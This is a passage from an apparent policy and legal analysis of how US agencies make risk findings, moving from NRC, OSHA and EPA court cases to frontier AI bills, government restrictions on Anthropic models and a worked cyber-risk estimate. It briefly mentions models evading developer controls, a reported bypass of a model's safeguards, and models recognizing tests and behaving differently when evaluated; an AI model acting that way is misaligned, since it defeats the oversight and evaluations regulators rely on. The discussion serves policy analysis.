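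Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Agencies often quote that passage, but the NRC had also given the justices specific reasons to defer. It had disclosed the uncertainty, and the zero was only one figure in a long table that served a limited purpose. The NRC had also offset any optimism in that figure by assuming elsewhere that all the radioactive gas in spent fuel would escape before workers sealed the site. The case is weaker support for an agency that hides its doubts or bases its whole decision on one speculative number.

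Deference did not save the NRC when it declined to study terrorism. A utility had applied to store spent fuel above ground at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and local groups wanted the environmental review to cover an attack. The NRC refused on four grounds:

- An attack was too far removed from the decision to grant a license.
- Nobody could quantify the risk, so an analysis would be meaningless.
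- NEPA doesn't require agencies to study the worst case.
- A public review was the wrong place to discuss security.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for not considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The judges reasoned that analysts can study likely methods of attack, a site's weak points and what each attack would release without knowing the probability of an attack. They also noted that the NRC had thoroughly reviewed security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that the danger was remote and speculative.

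The victory changed little at Diablo Canyon. As *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011) recounts, NRC staff then studied attacks on the storage casks and concluded that the casks' design, the form of the fuel and the site's low profile gave enough protection. The Ninth Circuit accepted that analysis. Other judges don't agree that NEPA covers terrorism. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes how the Third Circuit let the NRC relicense the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for 20 years without considering an attack from the air, because the court thought an attack was too weakly connected to the decision to renew a license.

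*New York v. NRC* (2012) concerned accident risks from spent reactor fuel. No permanent storage site had opened, and the NRC had concluded that plants could safely keep the fuel for 60 years after their licenses expired. The D.C. Circuit found three gaps in the NRC's analysis. The NRC had not considered what would happen if no site ever opened. It had judged future leaks from cooling pools mainly by past ones. It had also found a pool fire very unlikely without examining its consequences.

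The judges held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may ignore the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. A simple calculation supports them. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year has an expected cost of $1 a year if it would do $1 million of damage, and $1 million a year if it would do $1 trillion. An agency that looks only at the probability would treat these two accidents the same. The NRC then studied the consequences, and the same court upheld its new rule in 2016.

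### Legal questions and technical ones

For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who pays for federal observers on fishing boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. The Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Judges then set the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

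The Eleventh Circuit's 1992 decision involved both legal and technical questions. The court accepted OSHA's view that the statute allowed one rule for 428 substances, partly because that reading was reasonable. Today the judges would have to decide whether it was right. OSHA would still get deference on how many workers wheeze or get sore eyes at a given concentration, because that is a technical question. But whether such irritation can count as a "material impairment of health" is partly a legal question, so OSHA could no longer rely on judges to accept its reading.

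A ruling on ethylene oxide showed within weeks that courts still deferred to agencies on technical matters. In *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA* (August 2024), the D.C. Circuit let EPA use its own toxicity value for the gas in a rule for chemical plants, although Texas regulators had published a far less strict one. EPA had explained in detail why it disagreed with the Texas analysis. Critics now attack EPA's value for being thousands of times below natural levels. The same deference could protect a weaker EPA value if the agency explained the change and addressed its own earlier evidence.

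*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) applies the division to NEPA. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin. The board's environmental review ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit faulted it for not fully considering the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges interpret statutes themselves but owe agencies substantial deference on how much detail a review needs and how far it should trace a project's effects.

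This makes the Diablo Canyon ruling less secure. The Court did not address terrorism, but an agency could now argue that an attack by outsiders is a separate event that it may reasonably leave out. The 2012 ruling on waste looks more secure, since a fire in a plant's own cooling pool is plainly an effect of storing fuel there.

### Size of risk and quality of argument

The findings in the chemical cases are easier to compare in a common unit.

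| Hazard | Estimated risk per million people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide at 50 ppm, over a working life | 63,400 to 109,300 | Stricter limit upheld |
| Formaldehyde foam, over nine years | Up to 51 | Ban struck down |
| Red No. 19 dye, over a lifetime | At most 0.1 | FDA's approval struck down |
| Chloroform below its threshold | 0 | Goal of zero struck down |
| 428 workplace substances | None given for most | Limits struck down |

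A large risk leaves an agency more room for error, but neither the size of the estimate nor the quality of the data explains every ruling in the table. OSHA's ethylene oxide finding was upheld even though the individual studies were poor, because OSHA had estimated the risk of that substance at the concentration its rule allowed. The formaldehyde estimate failed because it described the wrong homes, and the 428 limits failed because most had no estimate.

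Answering contrary evidence seems to matter almost as much. OSHA answered the objections to its ethylene oxide studies one by one, including one about infected rats. It didn't address the contrary evidence on its short-term limit, and it lost on that issue before the same three judges. Answering objections is tedious, but it gives judges who can't assess the science themselves a way to tell whether the agency has assessed it.

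Stating an assumption openly also helps a finding survive review, but only while the evidence leaves the question open. Courts upheld the assumption that risk falls in a straight line to zero dose for ethylene oxide, where the case for a threshold was thin, but rejected it for chloroform, where EPA had accepted that there was a threshold. Agencies therefore have to revisit their default assumptions when new evidence arrives, which is a reason to state in advance what evidence would displace them.

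These patterns come from a few prominent cases in different circuits, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a court is to uphold a new finding. The Fifth Circuit, which rejected the formaldehyde ban, has often been harder on agencies than the D.C. Circuit, and companies can sometimes choose where to sue.

An agency can also get nearly all the science right and still lose in court because it did not meet the statute's requirements. In 1989, some sixty years after the first published reports of asbestos disease, EPA banned most asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991, largely because the law required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate rule and EPA had not shown that less burdensome rules would be inadequate. More evidence that asbestos kills people would not have fixed that problem. Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

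## Whether a federal agency could make a risk finding on frontier AI

Congress has never told an agency to assess the risks of frontier AI. An agency that wanted to restrict a model today would have to base its finding on a law written for something else, and the wording of that law would determine what the agency had to prove.

### What existing laws cover

| Agency | What it must find | Main obstacle for frontier AI |
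|---|---|---|
| OSHA | A significant risk to workers | Most potential victims aren't exposed at work |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | An "unreasonable risk of injury" from a consumer product | The law covers an "article", which may not include an online service |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A business practice likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers" | Consumers must be unable to avoid the injury, and benefits must not outweigh it |
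| Commerce Department, export controls | A threat to national security or foreign policy | The law covers exports and foreigners' access, not Americans' use at home |
| Commerce Department, foreign technology | An "undue" or "unacceptable" risk from technology tied to a foreign adversary | American models fall outside it |
| Defense Department | A risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | The law covers only what the department buys |

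OSHA has the most experience with risk findings but probably the least power over frontier AI. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination or testing at large employers, reasoning that the disease was mostly a danger of everyday life and not of work. The same reasoning would apply to an epidemic that began with an AI model.

The FTC's authority extends further. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company whose software let people print checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. Criminals used it to steal from people, most of whom had never dealt with the company, but the company had supplied the means and knew about the fraud. A developer that knowingly left a model open to criminals would be in a similar position. But in *Neovi* the FTC could show years of actual losses, and it would have none to show for a catastrophe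 that hasn't happened. Its authority is better suited to the slow harms of everyday use, because a small injury to each of many people can count as substantial. The developer would reply that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, so the case would depend largely on evidence of compulsive use.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. A case against one company's practices might survive that test, but a licensing system for all frontier models almost certainly would not if it were based on a law about unfair business practices.

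### What the bills would require the government to prove

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would not require a finding of risk. The Energy Department would test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including training data and model weights. Anyone who released one of these systems without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

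The department couldn't block a model for doing badly in the tests, so a cooperative developer could release one despite alarming results. In court, the government would only have to prove that the model was above the compute threshold and that the developer had not cooperated. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory power and no new funding, but considers compulsory disclosure backed by fines to be regulation in practice.

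The tests are supposed to measure "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". Read literally, the bill's definition of an adverse incident covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, whether or not anyone is harmed. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would qualify, so the likelihood is close to 100 percent for every model. The department would need a narrower definition and a scale of severity before it could base a risk finding on the results.

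Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, requires a risk finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

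According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order and make its own detailed case, separate from the findings of outside evaluators. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

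Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade the judge that its conclusion was correct. That is a much harder test than OSHA faces. For ethylene oxide, OSHA had to show only that a reasonable person could reach its conclusion from a set of flawed studies.

The word "imminent" may matter even more. The epidemic forecasters' estimates imply at least 1,200 added deaths a year on average, far more than 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that something unlikely to happen this year isn't imminent. OSHA can similarly ask a court to stop work when a danger could kill people before normal enforcement can remove it. But OSHA also sets permanent standards for less immediate dangers, whereas Commerce could not set standards for safe models under Anthropic's draft.

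Anthropic's earlier proposals used terms that would be easier to satisfy than "imminent". Its June framework, Anthropic (2026), defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law. Cimino added that ideas about pacing AI development were still too new to have become policy language.

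In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in companies, set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pace frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this waiting period.

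The government could enforce the waiting period without estimating harm. It would only have to show that a model was much stronger than its predecessor and that the developer had put it to work too soon. But Congress would still have to write the standard for blocking a training run and decide who must meet it. Compulsory risk assessments would at least require the developer to produce evidence, even if the government then had to persuade a court.

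| Proposal | Finding | Burden | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The developer did not cooperate | Government | Training records and unanswered requests |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce, before a judge who owes it no deference | Successful attacks on realistic targets, and signs that attackers have access |
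| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger model helped build its successor too soon | To be settled in the bill | Capability tests and the developer's logs |

Two other efforts would create more regular duties to assess risk. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require catastrophic-risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, which Stanton expects to improve the prospects for legislation, though the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles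 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

### Restrictions without a published assessment

The executive branch has already acted without these bills. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026), using export controls. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and that it had neither run formal tests nor agreed on thresholds in advance. The models returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

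A way around safeguards is evidence about exposure, but it doesn't establish what attackers could do with the model that they couldn't already do, or how much damage would follow. A commentator in Transformer's piece suspects that the government wasn't very worried about the model and was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic. A published risk finding would have let outsiders test that suspicion.

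A court could do little to force an agency to make a risk finding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a developer can't challenge a decision under that act as arbitrary. It can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, for example because answering a foreigner's question isn't exporting a model. Such claims are hard to win, and a restriction that lasts 19 days will usually end before a court rules.

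The testing framework is harder still to challenge. In an executive order that month, President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it. But OpenAI had already agreed, under pressure, to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed making this the long-term default but accepted it as the best way to a wider release.

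Judges normally review only an agency's final actions, meaning decisions with legal consequences, so they would not normally review a request that a company may refuse. A company could still sue if officials threatened it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a developer would have to prove the threat, and suing the government that reviews its next model could harm the developer even if it won.

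Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government therefore examines models whose developers can still add safeguards or withdraw them, but doesn't examine open models, which nobody can recall.

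### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 Anthropic sued, claiming violations of its constitutional rights, according to TechYes.

The law behind such labels concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions. The department's evidence was largely that a supplier had openly refused some contract terms. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the label. She found that the department had no legitimate basis for inferring possible sabotage from a company's open insistence on limits, and that it had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to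 suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it heard a challenge to that designation. It gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. By early September a court had struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

Like the courts in the chemical cases, Judge Lin asked whether the evidence matched the risk defined in the statute, even though the government had invoked national security. The court had no reason to decide whether Claude was dangerous, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much evidence of danger would be enough. It does help explain why Anthropic would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim quotes the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), who thinks the company now fears unfair enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement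 against everyone.

### A record for one model

Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department restrict a model that poses a significant risk of serious harm, subject to ordinary judicial review. The department might make a narrow finding that releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public would significantly increase the damage ransomware does to American businesses over the next year.

Commerce would have to specify the model's version and safeguards, because the risk depends on both. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, since developers' choices change it, and those choices also change the risk from a single model. The agency would also have to specify the baseline for comparison, which here is the damage expected if the model stays off the market.

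The evidence for hazard identification is already good. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, in six of ten attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 26 to 88 percent, and even a rate at the low end would mean the model can complete the attack. Anthropic has said that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The agency would also have to answer, in its record, the objection that the simulated network was undefended.

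The next step is to measure uplift. Commerce could pay for a trial in which moderately skilled testers attack a defended practice network, some with the model and some without. If the model raised their success rate from 20 to 40 percent, a trial with about 80 testers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Experts would then estimate what a trial can't measure, such as how many more attacks criminals would attempt.

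For exposure, Commerce needs the share of attackers who could get past the safeguards. The pieces combine as in this example, with invented figures and average damage of $1 million per successful attack:

| | Without the model | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.2% | 3% | 5% |
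| Annual damage if every attacker has the model | $200 million | $275 million | $450 million | $1 billion |
| Share of attackers who get past safeguards | | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Added damage | | $7.5 million | $100 million | $640 million |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of about 85, although no single input varies by more than a factor of eight. Both are extreme cases because they assume that every input errs in the same direction. Commerce would have to publish all three estimates, say how likely it considers each, and explain separately why it regards the result as significant. If Commerce had announced a threshold of $50 million before the trial, the central estimate would be twice that threshold.

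Commerce would also have to show that a restriction would help. If a downloadable model with the same abilities appeared after six months, blocking Mythos Preview would prevent about $50 million of damage before then, on the central estimate, and very little afterward. Commerce would have to weigh that benefit against defenders being slower to find flaws without the model.

### Default assumptions for AI

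The evidence would run out at several points in this calculation. EPA handles such gaps with published defaults, and no agency has any for AI. These are some that Commerce would need for the cyber finding, with the evidence that should displace each:

| Gap | Possible default | Evidence that would displace it |
|---|---|---|
| An update replaces the tested model | The new version keeps every dangerous ability of the old one | Tests of the new version, with its safeguards off |
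| Testers may not bring out all of a model's ability | Attackers can match the best result at the largest computing budget tested | Results that level off as the budget rises |
| The model may recognize a test | Bad behavior counts fully, while good behavior counts only if the model probably didn't recognize the test | Close agreement between tests and real use |
| Safeguards fail unevenly | Use the failure rate against the best known attack | Records of how real attackers fare |
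| Nobody has run an important test | Treat the ability as unknown, not absent | The test |
| Experts disagree | Report the median and use the mean for expected damage | A trial that measures the quantity in dispute |

Most of these defaults are cautious, but some are better founded than others. Experience supports the first, since abilities have usually grown from one model to the next. The second could badly overstate what ordinary criminals can do, since few of them will spend as much or prompt as well as a government institute. Commerce should probably apply it only to well-funded attackers. A developer could also contest the default on test recognition by citing the OpenAI study in which models behaved worse in tests than in real use.

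Publishing these defaults would bind Commerce as well as developers. If Commerce kept a default after a developer produced the evidence listed in the last column, it would repeat EPA's mistake with chloroform.

### Secret evidence and data that developers hold

Some of the best evidence about hacking is dangerous to publish. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for classified testing, and judges can read classified documents in private, but they are wary of secret evidence. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its American wind farms. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it relied only on the public record. Commerce would be wise to make a finding that would hold up without the classified evidence. It could publish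 its methods, success rates and reasoning while withholding the working attacks.

The developer holds most of the exposure data. Without a power to obtain it, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Commerce would have to guess what share of attackers get past the safeguards, and the developer could use its own logs to challenge the guess. With that power, Commerce would face a disclosure problem. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency can't base a rule on critical data that only the agency knows, since nobody else can check or criticize it. Developers will consider much of this data a trade secret. Commerce could release totals and let independent experts examine the rest under confidentiality agreements, but METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that disputes over redactions would be frequent.

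### Models that change before the rule does

In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Even an agency that issued a standard in two years would be regulating a model that most people had stopped using. If the developer released a new version every four months, it would have released six more by then.

An order against one company is faster than a general rule, but it covers only the model in the record. A rule could instead cover any model that passes a stated test, such as completing a given simulated attack at a given cost. The agency would have to show that passing the test indicates a significant risk for any model. This would be hard to show, but the evidence wouldn't become outdated with each release. If the rule covered many kinds of hazard, the agency would also need to support each test separately,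 or the whole rule could fail, as OSHA's rule for 428 substances did.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that thresholds based on training compute miss what later training adds to a model. It recommends using compute as a screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for material changes after training, incident reporting and attention to how the developer releases the model.

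### The "Gold Standard Science" order

The May 2025 executive order on federal science, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, also makes a risk finding harder. It tells agencies not to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. It also requires them to document uncertainty, including how it spreads through a model, and to share the data and models behind important findings, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

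The first instruction seems to be mainly about unlikely assumptions rather than unlikely events, since the order's own example is a climate scenario that assumes more coal use than recoverable reserves would allow. An analyst who makes the unlikely assumption that every attacker gets past the safeguards will overstate the risk, whereas "There is a 1 percent chance of an epidemic this year" may be an accurate statement about an unlikely event. An opponent of AI regulation could still cite the instruction against any finding about catastrophe, but a statute about catastrophic risk would make unlikely events pertinent by definition.

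The cyber finding would mostly comply with the order if Commerce relied on its central estimate and showed the high estimate as a sensitivity test. Using the high value for every input would conflict with the order, and would be poor analysis anyway. Like most such orders, this one gives private parties no right to sue over a violation. The order would mainly matter when political appointees decide whether a draft finding is too speculative to publish.

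### Moving the burden of proof

Congress could avoid some of these problems by making developers prove that their models are safe, as it does for makers of pesticides and drugs. METR's reviewers thought in October that Anthropic's low rating for misalignment was probably right but poorly supported. Neither an agency that had to prove a significant risk nor a developer that had to prove safety could do so with that review, so the outcome would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

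The developer has the data, the model and the staff who understand it, so it can usually produce evidence more cheaply than the government. Bearing the burden of proof would also give it a reason to invest in better tests. But someone has to decide how much proof is enough. Nobody can show that a model will never help an attacker, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. Large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, and some users would switch to foreign downloadable models that no American agency had approved.

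The agency's speed also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI, the federal AI testing center, to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely.

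### Letting Congress set the trigger

Congress could also set the trigger for a restriction in advance, as it did when it banned color additives that cause cancer in animals. A court would then decide only whether the model met the trigger. This works well for duties that impose little burden if the trigger is wrong, such as reporting and testing. Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that capability may eventually be a better test, since the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

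A fixed trigger is riskier when it leads to a ban. The color additive law forced the FDA to prohibit a dye with a trivial cancer risk, and a badly chosen AI trigger could likewise force a ban on a harmless model while missing a dangerous one. Updating the trigger could also be slow. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

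The most workable arrangement probably uses each approach where the evidence is strongest. Congress would set a compute and spending threshold that triggers testing and disclosure. If a published test then showed that a model had a dangerous ability, the model would face a short delay, during which the developer would have to show that its safeguards hold against the best known attack. To restrict the model for longer, the agency would have to publish a finding of significant risk and defend it under ordinary judicial review. A 60-day delay would have covered the entire June restriction on Anthropic's models, but the government would have needed a test result to start the delay and a published finding to extend it.
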